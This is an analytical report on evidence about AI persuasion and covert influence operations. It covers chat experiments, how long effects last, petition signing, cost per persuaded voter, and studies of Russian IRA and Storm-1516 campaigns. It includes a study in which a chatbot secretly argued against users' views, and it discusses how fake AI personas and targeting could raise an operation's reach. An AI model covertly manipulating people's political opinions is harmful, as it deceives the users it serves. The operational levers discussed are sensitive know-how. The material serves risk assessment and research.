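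The results on conversation are harder to reconcile, because the Science study found it significantly more persuasive than a static message. Some of the difference may come from the instructions Argyle and colleagues gave the arguing chatbot. They told it to persuade the way ordinary citizens do, who don't usually cite dozens of facts. If conversation helps mainly by making room for more claims, a short chat with few of them would have little advantage over a well-written paragraph. The models also differed, and Argyle and colleagues caution that longer conversations might give other results.

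The weak effect of tailoring is somewhat reassuring about influence operations, but targeting also includes choosing whom to contact. In Anthropic's polarization scenario, a model's task is to write messages suited to each group's culture, and these experiments suggest that this tailoring may add little to the effect on each reader. However, an operator who finds the 500 residents who are undecided about a candidate benefits even if all 500 get the same message.

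### AI against human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people who had strong reasons to do well. In their experiments on political attitudes, UK participants discussed one of ten policies over text, for a median of 14 minutes in the first experiment. The human persuaders included ordinary survey workers, the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the policies and did an average of eight hours of paid research. The most successful persuaders in each expert group could win up to £1,000.

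| Persuader | Effect compared with a neutral chat (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. Among participants who started out opposed to a policy, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up in favour, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group of persuaders. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average.

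The researchers then tested a version of the AI limited to roughly the debaters' message length and response time. The AI normally answered in less than a second with an average of 294 words, whereas the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54. With these limits, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by roughly 12 points each, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7.

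A fake persona on social media faces much the same constraint. If a supposed retired nurse answers every comment within a second and at essay length, other users will soon suspect a machine. To pass as a person, the model has to write short messages and pause between them, which removes most of its advantage over the best humans. Even so, an operator who could previously hire only mediocre writers would have one as persuasive as a coached debating champion on every account, at any hour and in any language the model writes well.

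### What the experimenters provide

All of these effects depend on conditions that a covert campaign would have to create, starting with a willing listener. The participants had signed up for a study, and in the Nature experiments they knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Hackenburg and colleagues note that their participants, who volunteered for online conversations about politics, may also be easier to persuade with arguments than people who avoid such conversations, although the AI's advantage appeared in nearly all the subgroups they examined.

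The experimenters also secure participants' attention. In Argyle and colleagues' experiments, participants earned $3 for the survey, and those in the interactive conditions had to complete six turns of conversation before they could continue it. Someone who receives a message from a stranger can ignore it. If 1% of the people a persona contacts stay long enough to have the full 13-point effect, and no one else is affected, the average effect across everyone contacted is 0.13 points. The 1% is hypothetical, and the few who stay might be unusually persuadable or unusually fond of arguing.

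Making the model 10% more persuasive would raise that average to 0.143, while keeping 2% of people instead of 1% would double it. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that exposure to online content varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure, so exposure may matter more for mass persuasion. Rand, a senior author of both December 2025 studies, accepts that it is hard to get people to engage with a chatbot at all.

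Cost estimates have the same problem. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on two survey experiments that estimated the cost of persuading a voter at $48 to $75 by chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The traditional methods were still easier to use on a large scale. Campaigns can pay to reach a million more television viewers, but they have no similar way to find a million people who want to discuss a policy like the minimum wage with a chatbot.

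In Lin and co-authors' experiment, each participant also heard only one side, from either a pro-Harris or a pro-Trump chatbot. In a real election, the same voter would hear from both parties, the news and probably relatives. A rival campaign could also respond with an equally persuasive AI. The two might largely cancel out, though perhaps not if one side has better facts or reaches people first. An experiment could test this by having each participant talk with both chatbots in random order.

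Finally, the conversations ran on the researchers' own survey pages, where no platform was trying to detect and suspend the persuader. The models also rarely refused to take part. Chen and colleagues recorded one refusal across both experiments, in a conversation where Claude discussed both sides instead of arguing for one. Their requests concerned ordinary policy arguments, so the low refusal rate is weak evidence about whether the same models would impersonate voters.

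Everyday conversations with general-purpose chatbots do come close to the experimental conditions. Hundreds of millions of people talk with these chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and they choose to pay attention. Chen and colleagues worry that a malicious actor could gain control of such a system and use people's reliance on it for mass persuasion. The experiments are much better evidence about that danger than about networks of fake accounts, because the listener, the format and the length of the conversation are all similar to those in the experiments.

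### An acknowledged chatbot and a fake person

Influence campaigns publish mostly one-way content, such as posts and articles. Experiments with single written messages are closer to this than chat experiments are, and they show that AI-written text can change opinions without a conversation. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments with 4,829 participants that reading AI-written messages shifted attitudes on several policies, including divisive ones such as an assault weapons ban. In Argyle and colleagues' experiments, single messages moved people about as much as chats did.

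The articles that Bogus Bylines placed in real outlets most resemble these messages, since someone who opens an article has chosen to read it. A comment under somebody else's video exposes people to much less persuasion. Even the AI that had to write at human length sent six or seven messages, with about two checkable claims in each, to a person who read them all. A single post has room for perhaps one or two claims and may get half a second of attention. Argyle and colleagues expect that their effects might shrink in the real world, where people face more distractions.

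A fake person also has advantages that an acknowledged chatbot lacks. It can claim to be a neighbour or a fellow veteran, agree with twenty other fake people, repeat a point for months and befriend people. The experiments described here mostly measured one encounter with a stranger or a machine, so they can't show how much these advantages add. Hackenburg and colleagues note that existing relationships can make text messages unusually effective. A 14-minute chat with a stranger may therefore understate the influence of a persona established in a community.

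AI-written arguments seem able to persuade people whether they think the author is a human or an AI. Waldron describes a separate study in which such arguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when participants thought they were talking with a human expert. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

Beliefs about a speaker's motives, however, can affect persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect. Each participant discussed one such belief with ChatGPT over three rounds. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed.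 The strongest version added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 after the strongest warning, a 28% reduction in persuasion (margin of error 16% to 40%). Among people who had started with strong agreement, 34.4% completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22.1% with one. Warned participants wrote more and argued back more, so the warning seems to have changed how they listened without making them lose interest.

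The warning may have reduced the effect by somewhat more than 28%. Every group in this experiment had the conversation, so there is no measure of how much answers would have changed without it. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people for holding a belief firmly, and some of them would probably have given a milder answer the second time anyway. If that accounted for 0.2 points of the change in each group, the conversation itself accounted for 1.00 point without a warning and 0.66 with one, a reduction of 34%. On either calculation, most of the effect remained, even though participants had read the warning only minutes earlier.

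An influence operation hides this kind of information. Readers of the Burke Institute's papers or Mia Clark's research didn't know that Russian operators were behind them, so they had less reason to argue back. If the result carries over, a notice naming a campaign's sponsor would protect readers better than a label saying that AI wrote the text, though many would still be persuaded. It may well not carry over, because the experiment tested a well-known chatbot correcting economic misconceptions under instructions to be truthful. Participants were also warned before the conversation began, whereas the public usually learns who ran an operation after people have read its material.

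## From a survey answer to lasting opinion, action and a population shift

Most AI persuasion experiments measure opinion within minutes of a conversation. A campaign needs to change enough people's opinions, and for those changes to last until people vote or otherwise act. Several research teams have surveyed their participants again weeks or months later, and a few have recorded what people did as well as what they thought.

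### How much of the effect lasts

Researchers measure persistence by asking the same participants the same questions again later. If a chat raises support 10 points above the control group's, and the gap is 4 points a month later, 40% of the effect remains.

In the Science study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) checked opinions again a month after people had talked with GPT-4o. Lin and co-authors also waited about a month in their US election experiment, and about a third of the effect remained, according to Vargiu and Nai. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) waited five weeks after a Claude model had argued for lower college tuition for illegal immigrants. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez,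 Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a side test in which a chatbot presented social media favourably, and checked opinions three weeks later. The longest follow-up was in the comparison of AI with debaters and canvassers, whose participants Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again in September 2026.

| Subject of the conversation | Time until the follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
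| Social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| US presidential candidates | about 1 month | about a third |
| UK policies (Science study) | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Tuition for illegal immigrants | 5 weeks | 57% or about 38%, depending on the measure |
| UK policies (AI against human experts) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The two figures for the tuition experiment come from the same people. Averaged across three questions, the effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 points on a five-point scale, so 57% remained. The share of people who supported the tuition policy rose by about 13 percentage points at first and was still about 5 points higher at the follow-up, so 38% of the increase remained. The two figures can differ because someone who moves back from "agree" to "neither" no longer counts as a supporter but may still view the policy more favorably than before.

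The effect seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If it shrank by 60% every month, only about 1% would be left after five months. In the longest follow-up, at ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (uncertainty range 0.4 to 3.3), so about 15% remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The comparison between one month and ten is rough because the experiments used different models and issues.

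Many participants never answer the second survey. In the tuition experiment, 3,412 of 5,198 people answered it, so about a third dropped out. In the longest follow-up, 2,782 of roughly 4,000 answered. Dropout could bias the results. For example, if people the AI had irritated were more likely to ignore the invitation, the lasting effect would look too large. Hackenburg and colleagues found no difference in return rates between people who had talked with AI and those who had talked with humans, and the AI's lead remained after they adjusted for dropout.

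An influence campaign would usually deliver many short items instead of one long chat. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) estimate that the effect of one short partisan article or video clip can last up to a week. They also conclude that properly testing whether the effects of repeated exposure add up would require an unrealistic number of participants, so it is hard to say whether the fiftieth post from a fake account adds to the effect of the first 49 or only replaces what has faded.

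### Getting people to act

A changed opinion is useful to most campaigns only if it leads to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions. Its two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people in the UK. Each participant got one of eight petitions, on subjects such as electoral reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. An AI model then tried to persuade the participant to sign, without revealing that this was its purpose. The conversations lasted about seven minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling.

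To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished. The AI conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. Better prompts explain only part of the difference between the experiments, because the effect of one prompt used in both, which told the model to supply facts about the issue, also rose from about 12 points to 16.

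The conversations also affected what people did with money. In the first experiment, participants gave the organisation an average of 8 pence more from their study bonus, and the share who kept a donation with it when they could switch to another charity was 11.3 percentage points higher. Participants also clicked a button to raise money for it slightly more often, but this result depended on a single petition, about child poverty.

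Hackenburg and colleagues then compared the effects on opinion and on action. Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the increase in support for a petition had almost no relation to the increase in signing it (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18. Strategies from which people reported learning more also changed opinions more (a correlation of about 0.85 in both experiments), but they did not produce more signatures.

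The eight strategies included stirring up emotion, making a concrete plan to act, and asking for a series of growing commitments. The information strategy was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies did best, at 23.7 points.

The evidence that information affects opinion and action differently is fairly strong, because the researchers assigned the prompts at random and saw the pattern twice. The lack of correlation between opinion change and action is weaker evidence. With 15 combinations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight strategies the range is wider. The correlation also compares prompts and models rather than individuals, so the people whose opinions changed most may still have been the most likely to sign.

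An opinion test can therefore understate or overstate a model's influence on action. It can understate that influence because some conversations mobilise people who already agree. In the petition study, opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mostly among those who had. Some strategies raised signing by more than 16 points without a significant change in opinion. An opinion test can also overstate influence on action, because a model that uses a long list of facts may change people's minds without leading them to act. A developer who ranked models by how far they moved opinions could misjudge which one was best at getting people to act.

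The participants could sign a petition in a minute, as soon as the conversation ended, but voting takes longer and usually happens weeks later. The closest evidence on voting comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025, in *Nature*), which asked people how likely they were to vote and for whom, and so measured intentions rather than actual votes. The pro-Harris chatbot raised Harris supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 2.4 points out of 100, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump supporters' by 2.6. The share intending to vote for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump.

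Neither chatbot made the other side's supporters noticeably less likely to vote. This is weak evidence about voter suppression, because the chatbots were promoting a candidate and weren't trying to discourage anyone from voting.

How long an effect needs to last depends on the action. In their experiment with professional fundraisers, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Talking with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking with a fundraiser. About four and a half months later, participants got another £1, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave. The charity still had the first donations, and a petition signature likewise counts even if the signer forgets the cause. But a campaign aimed at an election needs its effect to last until people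 vote.

### What ordinary campaigns achieve

Openly run election campaigns are a useful comparison because researchers have tested them on real voters for years. In a 2018 meta-analysis, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled the results of 49 field experiments on campaign contact in the United States, such as mail, phone calls and doorstep visits. Their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Some early contact did change opinions when researchers measured them straight away, but the change faded before election day.

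Party loyalty probably explains much of this. By the time of a general election, most voters know which party they prefer, and they learn little from one more leaflet. Kalla and Broockman found larger effects in primaries and ballot-measure votes, where party labels help voters less. The large AI effects on the Massachusetts ballot proposal fit this pattern.

Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) report on a similarly large test of digital advertising, an $8.9 million programme of social media advertisements against Donald Trump that ran for eight months before the 2020 election. The experiment covered two million voters in five closely contested states. The programme had no detectable effect on average turnout. Turnout rose by an estimated 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump, and the difference between the two groups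 was only just statistically significant.

These campaigns had professional staff, legal access to voters and plenty of money, and they still moved very few people. An influence operation might get different results because it can hide its source and lie more freely, but it would be a mistake to assume that competent campaigns normally have large effects.

### Why effects shrink outside surveys

Velez and colleagues directly measured the difference between a survey and ordinary use. They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and had 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's view on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation on the subject at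 the end.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a proposal for $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted support by 21 percentage points and the stealth campaign by 1, which isn't distinguishable from zero.

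Part of the explanation is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only 3.4% of the conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. Exposure was this low even though the researchers had chosen a topic that touches on jobs and money, paid people to have ten conversations a week, and eventually added prompts to encourage economic questions. Abortion would have been much harder to introduce, since it came up in only 0.04% of conversations.

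Weaker persuasion seems to explain more of the gap than low exposure does. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who received at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Adjusting for this gives an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on people who received the message. Low exposure therefore accounts for roughly a factor of two and weaker persuasion for a factor of five, although the margins of error are wide. A typical stealth conversation contained 54 words in sentences naming basic income, compared with 212 in the open one, and a passing remark gives people less to think about. The effect may also have faded before it was measured, since it looked larger among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey.

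More frequent mentions didn't help either. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views didn't change more. Weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up. Users exposed to the covert persuasion were also more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

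The experiment tested a company steering its own users, not a network of fake accounts. A fake account can post about its chosen subject at any time, but its readers haven't already asked it a question.

### The chain as a calculation

A simple formula combines these losses:

net people changed = population × share reached × share attending × persuasion effect × share retained

The share reached is the proportion of the population whose screens show the message, and the share attending is the proportion of those people who take it in. The persuasion effect is the percentage of attentive people the message wins over, minus the percentage it pushes the other way. The share retained is the proportion of that effect still present when it matters.

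The table applies the formula to a country of 10 million people, using illustrative numbers. In the first case, a campaign publishes posts that reach 2% of the population, and a tenth of those people pay attention. In the second, 30% of the population has a full conversation with a persuasive chatbot, so everyone the chatbot reaches is paying attention.

| Step | Posts | Full conversations |
|---|---|---|
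| Population | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Reached | 200,000 (2%) | 3,000,000 (30%) |
| Attending | 20,000 (10%) | 3,000,000 (100%) |
| Changed at first | 600 (3 points) | 90,000 (3 points) |
| Still changed later | 240 (40%) | 36,000 (40%) |
| Share of the population | 0.0024% | 0.36% |

The second campaign changes 150 times as many people as the first, though both are equally persuasive. A full conversation would probably persuade a larger share of people than a post would. If support rose by 13 points, as it did in the tuition experiment, instead of 3, the second campaign would change 156,000 people, or about 1.6%.

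The factors multiply, so doubling any one doubles the result, but some are much easier to double than others. Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

The formula treats attention as all or nothing and leaves out people who pass the message on to friends. It also assumes that the people who pay attention are as easy to persuade as the participants in an experiment, although those who follow politics closely often have the firmest views. To count votes, it would need another factor for turnout.

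A campaign execution score is relevant mainly to the share reached and does not directly measure the other three factors. A model that opens accounts reliably and recovers from suspensions will keep more posts online. About a quarter of Doppelgänger's quote-posts were still visible after X's suspensions. If the posts in the first column had suffered the same losses, and a better model could avoid them all, the campaign might reach four times as many people and change 960 instead of 240. This is an overestimate, because many of the extra posts would reach the same people.

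### When a small shift matters

A change of 240 people in 10 million will almost never decide an election, but some elections are very close. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the US presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Each voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the gap between them by two votes, so 240 switches would change it by 480. The second campaign's 36,000 switches could reverse a result with a margin of up to 0.72% of the population. Velez and colleagues also accept that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close race.

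An operator can't easily predict which elections will be that close, and rival campaigns are competing for the same voters. Afterwards, it would be very hard to prove that the operation had changed the result, and no ordinary opinion poll could detect a shift of 0.36%.

Targeting a small group is a more dependable way to produce a large shift. Suppose, again for illustration, that 200 members of a local party are choosing a candidate, and fake personas contact all of them in the days before the vote. If half of them reply, and the conversations have a 13-point effect that hasn't yet faded, 13 members change their vote. That is 6.5% of the group, enough to overturn many contests. But the personas may struggle to gain trust, because members may know each other and wonder who the newcomers are.

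### What a persuaded voter costs

To account for the difficulty of finding an audience, Chen and colleagues estimated the cost per persuaded voter, which is the cost of one contact divided by the lasting effect. In their survey experiments, chatbots and campaign videos were about equally persuasive once people were exposed to them. They then tried three ways of getting people to talk with a chatbot: advertising on Meta's platforms without offering payment, advertising there with an offer of $1, and recruiting on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

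| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users offered $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid Prolific users | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| Video advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

The chatbots' apparent advantage depends almost entirely on the third column. Chen and colleagues assumed that a video would be only 1% as effective in the real world as in their survey, but that a chatbot would lose none of its effect. The 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 experts. The median estimate was 14%, which would reduce the video's cost to about $7 per persuaded voter. Applying the same 14% to the chatbots would raise their cost to roughly $340 to $530. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they made conservative assumptions about video and may have overstated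 the chatbots' effect, partly because people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than those on Prolific.

The cost per contact also depends on what counts as a conversation. The $2.64 figure includes 102 people who wrote at least one message. Of these, 73 wrote two or more, and counting only them would raise the cost per persuaded voter from $53 to about $73.

Finding enough willing people was the larger problem. The advertisement offering $1 reached 8,253 users, and fewer than 1% of them exchanged at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would yield about 57,000 votes. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the US, enough for about 5,500 votes.

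Newer models have probably improved the figures for chatbots. In an August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, chatbots immediately raised support for the same tuition policy by about 20 points, compared with about 13 points in December 2024. If the same share of the effect lasted, the cheapest method would cost about $31 per persuaded voter instead of $48. But the researchers measured the newer models' effects only immediately after the conversation, and a more persuasive model doesn't make strangers more willing to start talking.

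The language model accounted for only about 5 cents of the $3.68 cost of an unpaid conversation, and advertisements for almost all the rest, so cheaper models would save very little. An operator who approached people through fake accounts could avoid the advertising bill, but would have to replace suspended accounts, and most strangers wouldn't answer. Chen and colleagues didn't estimate the cost of that approach, and they note that flooding social media with AI content could be cheaper than using chatbots.

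## What real campaigns did to opinion and attention

The estimates so far combine reach figures from some studies with persuasion effects from others. A few researchers have checked whether opinions changed among people reached by a real influence campaign. Most of this work concerns the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian organisation with close links to the government, whose staff posed as Americans on social media around the 2016 US presidential election. Two studies of its activity on Twitter found no detectable change in opinion. A newer study of a different Russian campaign found a clear change in what people talked about and looked up.

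The IRA worked without modern language models, so the first two studies are evidence about how people respond to covert campaigns, not about what AI adds to them.

### Russian accounts on Twitter

In *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) compared people who had come across the IRA's accounts on their own with people who hadn't. The ideal study would send Russian-style propaganda to randomly chosen voters, but they rule this out as highly unethical.

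The researchers surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week, asking them the same questions in October and again in November 2017. Twitter gave the researchers a list of 4,256 IRA accounts. They counted a participant as having interacted with the IRA if the participant liked or retweeted its posts, followed one of its accounts, or followed someone who mentioned one. About 19% had ever done so, but such interactions made up only 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets.

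To detect a change, the researchers needed people who first interacted with the IRA between the two surveys. They had only 44, and compared them with a group of 1,106. They found no significant effect on any of six outcomes, which covered hostility towards the other party, political views, and the political accounts people followed on Twitter. A longer comparison, from 2016 to 2018, included 213 people who had interacted with the IRA, 67 of them at least three times. The people in this group didn't become more ideologically extreme either.

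Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied the 2016 US election. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in three waves between April and October 2016, then asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected the 1.2 billion posts from accounts these users followed and searched them for material from accounts that Twitter had linked to foreign governments. They call this potential exposure because they couldn't tell which posts people saw.

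IRA posts appeared in the feeds of an estimated 32 million Americans in the eight months before the election, mostly because ordinary users had retweeted them. Just 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, along with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median respondent's feed contained no Russian posts. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump, got about nine times as many as Democrats or independents.

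People with more Russian posts in their feeds did not change their views on eight policy issues any differently from people with fewer, and they did not come to see the candidates as further apart. The estimated effect on voting was a loss of 0.18 percentage points for Trump, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78 points.

### What the null results exclude

A null result rules out only effects large enough for the study to detect. In a simple comparison of 44 people with 1,106, researchers would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is large for political persuasion. Bail and colleagues' main result is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect but weak evidence against a modest one. Twitter had also suspended many of the IRA's accounts by the time of the study, cutting the number active each day from about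 300 to about 100.

Eady and colleagues could set tighter limits, ruling out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of their 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarisation. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, for example, that limit would be 5 points. They could then have missed an effect as large as the 3.9 points by which a chatbot moved Trump voters towards Kamala Harris.

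The limit on votes is more informative. Eady and colleagues compare it with Trump's winning margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points. They wrongly call this his closest win (Michigan was closer), but Hillary Clinton would have needed Wisconsin as well as Michigan and Pennsylvania to take the presidency. The upper end of their range is a gain of 0.78 points, but only among Twitter users, who were about a fifth of American adults. If nobody else was affected, that is about 0.16 points among all adults. Even if every one of those votes was a switch from Clinton to Trump, which counts twice in the margin, the margin would have moved by about 0.33 points, less than half of what Clinton needed in Wisconsin.

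That calculation assumes the estimate is causal, and Eady and colleagues stress that it may not be. People's choices about whom to follow determined how many Russian posts reached them. Eady and colleagues reduce this problem by tracking changes within each person, but something else could still have pushed heavily exposed people in the opposite direction from the posts and hidden a real effect. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* raises the same objection to Bail and colleagues' study. It also cites a working paper in which Twitter users behaved differently after IRA bots contacted them, though that evidence is correlational too.

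The study also contains very little information about how heavy exposure would affect undecided voters, because about 15 of the 1,496 respondents (1%) received most of the exposure, and many of them were probably strong Republicans. An operation that found undecided voters and concentrated on them might get a different result.

Neither study covers the hacking and leaking of Democratic emails, or Facebook, where by the company's estimate 126 million people could have seen Russian material. Both studies compare people who encountered the campaign directly with people who didn't. If Russian posts changed a conversation that everyone then took part in, they would affect both groups, and the comparison could show no difference.

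### A fabricated purchase and its audience

In *State-sponsored agenda setting* (2026), Clemson University researchers Warren, Linvill and Saucier looked for that kind of change by tracking false stories about Volodymyr Zelenskyy into Google searches. The stories came from Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that plants fabricated stories in places such as imitation news sites, then pays social media influencers to spread them until ordinary users repeat them unprompted. Researchers call this narrative laundering, because each step makes a story's origin harder to see.

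Between July 2023 and December 2024, Storm-1516 released 11 stories about luxury purchases supposedly made by Zelenskyy or his wife, Olena Zelenska, including yachts, a French vineyard, a Bugatti and Cartier jewellery. These stories are easy to study because they contain unusual words. For example, hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before the jewellery story appeared, and people discussing that story can hardly avoid the word "Cartier".

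For each story, the researchers compared the four weeks before its release with the week of release and the four weeks after. They measured the share of X posts about the couple that contained the story's keywords, and the equivalent share of Google searches. They also used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to classify 40,000 randomly chosen posts by whether they implied that Zelenskyy was corrupt. The table gives the average share before release and the change from that average, in percentage points. An asterisk marks changes too small or uncertain to distinguish from zero.

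| Period | X posts with the story's keywords | X posts implying corruption | Google searches with the story's keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before | under 0.1% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Week of release | +7.6 | +6.8 | +5.3 |
| One week later | +0.9 | −0.6* | +2.5 |
| Two weeks later | +1.6* | −0.6* | +0.8 |
| Three weeks later | +0.3* | +2.0* | +0.4* |

X averaged about 75,000 posts a day about the couple, so 7.6% of an ordinary week's posts about them would be roughly 40,000. Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix that any marketing company would be proud of such a share. The second column suggests that the new story added to other accusations of corruption rather than replacing them.

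The effect on talk of corruption was gone a week later, so the campaign had to keep supplying new stories. Across the 78 weeks of the study, the 11 stories raised the share of posts implying corruption by about one percentage point. Warren and colleagues describe this as an increase of about 10%, measured against the starting share. They also estimate that the whole campaign, which released nearly one story a week, could have influenced 7% to 10% of the discussion of its chosen topics. This assumes that the other known stories had as much effect as the 11 in the study, which they may not have.

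### How firm the estimates are

The keyword results are hard to attribute to anything but the stories. Use of the keywords rose after all 11 stories, and thousands of people would be unlikely to suddenly connect Zelenskyy with a Bugatti otherwise. The corruption results are less certain because operators choose when to publish. If they released a story in a week when aid to Ukraine was already in the news, some of the extra talk of corruption would have happened anyway. Warren and colleagues assume that no such event coincided with the releases.

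Two research assistants checked 299 posts and found that the language model had identified only 58% of those that implied corruption. It often missed posts because it couldn't see an attached image or the rest of the thread. These errors probably make the starting share of 10% too low, but they would distort the estimated increase only if the model was unusually good or bad at recognising posts related to Storm-1516's stories.

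Eleven stories are a small sample, and the uncertainty is largest for searches. The 5.3-point increase in the week of release could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 10 points. A share can also mislead when the total changes. X had about 15,000 posts about the couple on the quietest days and 570,000 on the busiest. A story with 5,000 posts would take up a third of the conversation on a quiet day and less than 1% on the busiest.

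Some of the posts could have come from the campaign's own accounts, including the paid influencers. To roughly exclude bots, Warren and colleagues repeated the analysis without the fifth of posters who had the fewest followers. The results were similar or larger. This check wouldn't remove a paid influencer with 200,000 followers, but a few influencers couldn't write tens of thousands of posts alone.

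### Why a search counts as an effect

Google searches are the best evidence that real people noticed the stories. Someone who searches for "Zelenskyy Bugatti" would almost certainly not have done so without the campaign, and has given the story a few seconds of deliberate attention, which is more than most posts get.

Google's data show that the operators chose the question that thousands of people asked about Ukraine's president that week, even if many of them found a good answer. The searches aren't evidence that people believed the claim, because the data don't separate believers from doubters. Some people may have been checking a claim they found ridiculous, and anyone who already fully believed it would have had less reason to search.

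Fact-checkers examined nearly all the stories, often quickly, but only 0.3% of the posts about Zelenskyy fact-checked claims of corruption, while 10.3% supported them. Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that fact-checking is a weak countermeasure. It certainly does little to shift what people discuss, though people who searched may have read a fact-check without posting about it.

### Two views of the same evidence

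In 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. One of their main reasons was that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. The internet already contained far more false material than most people wanted to read, so producing more of it, or better versions, would change little. The Twitter studies fit this argument. The IRA's posts reached mainly committed partisans, and people's feeds contained far more mainstream news. Eady and colleagues say their results counter the view that such campaigns can easily manipulate ordinary users.

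Linvill and Warren accept the null results but think they apply only to a narrow question. They argue that a campaign can succeed by changing what people discuss, because politicians use those discussions to judge what their supporters think. They cite research showing that US legislators are more likely to follow the topics their supporters discuss on Twitter than to set them. A lawmaker who sees supporters constantly discussing Zelenskyy's yachts may turn against aid to Ukraine even if no supporter has changed their mind.

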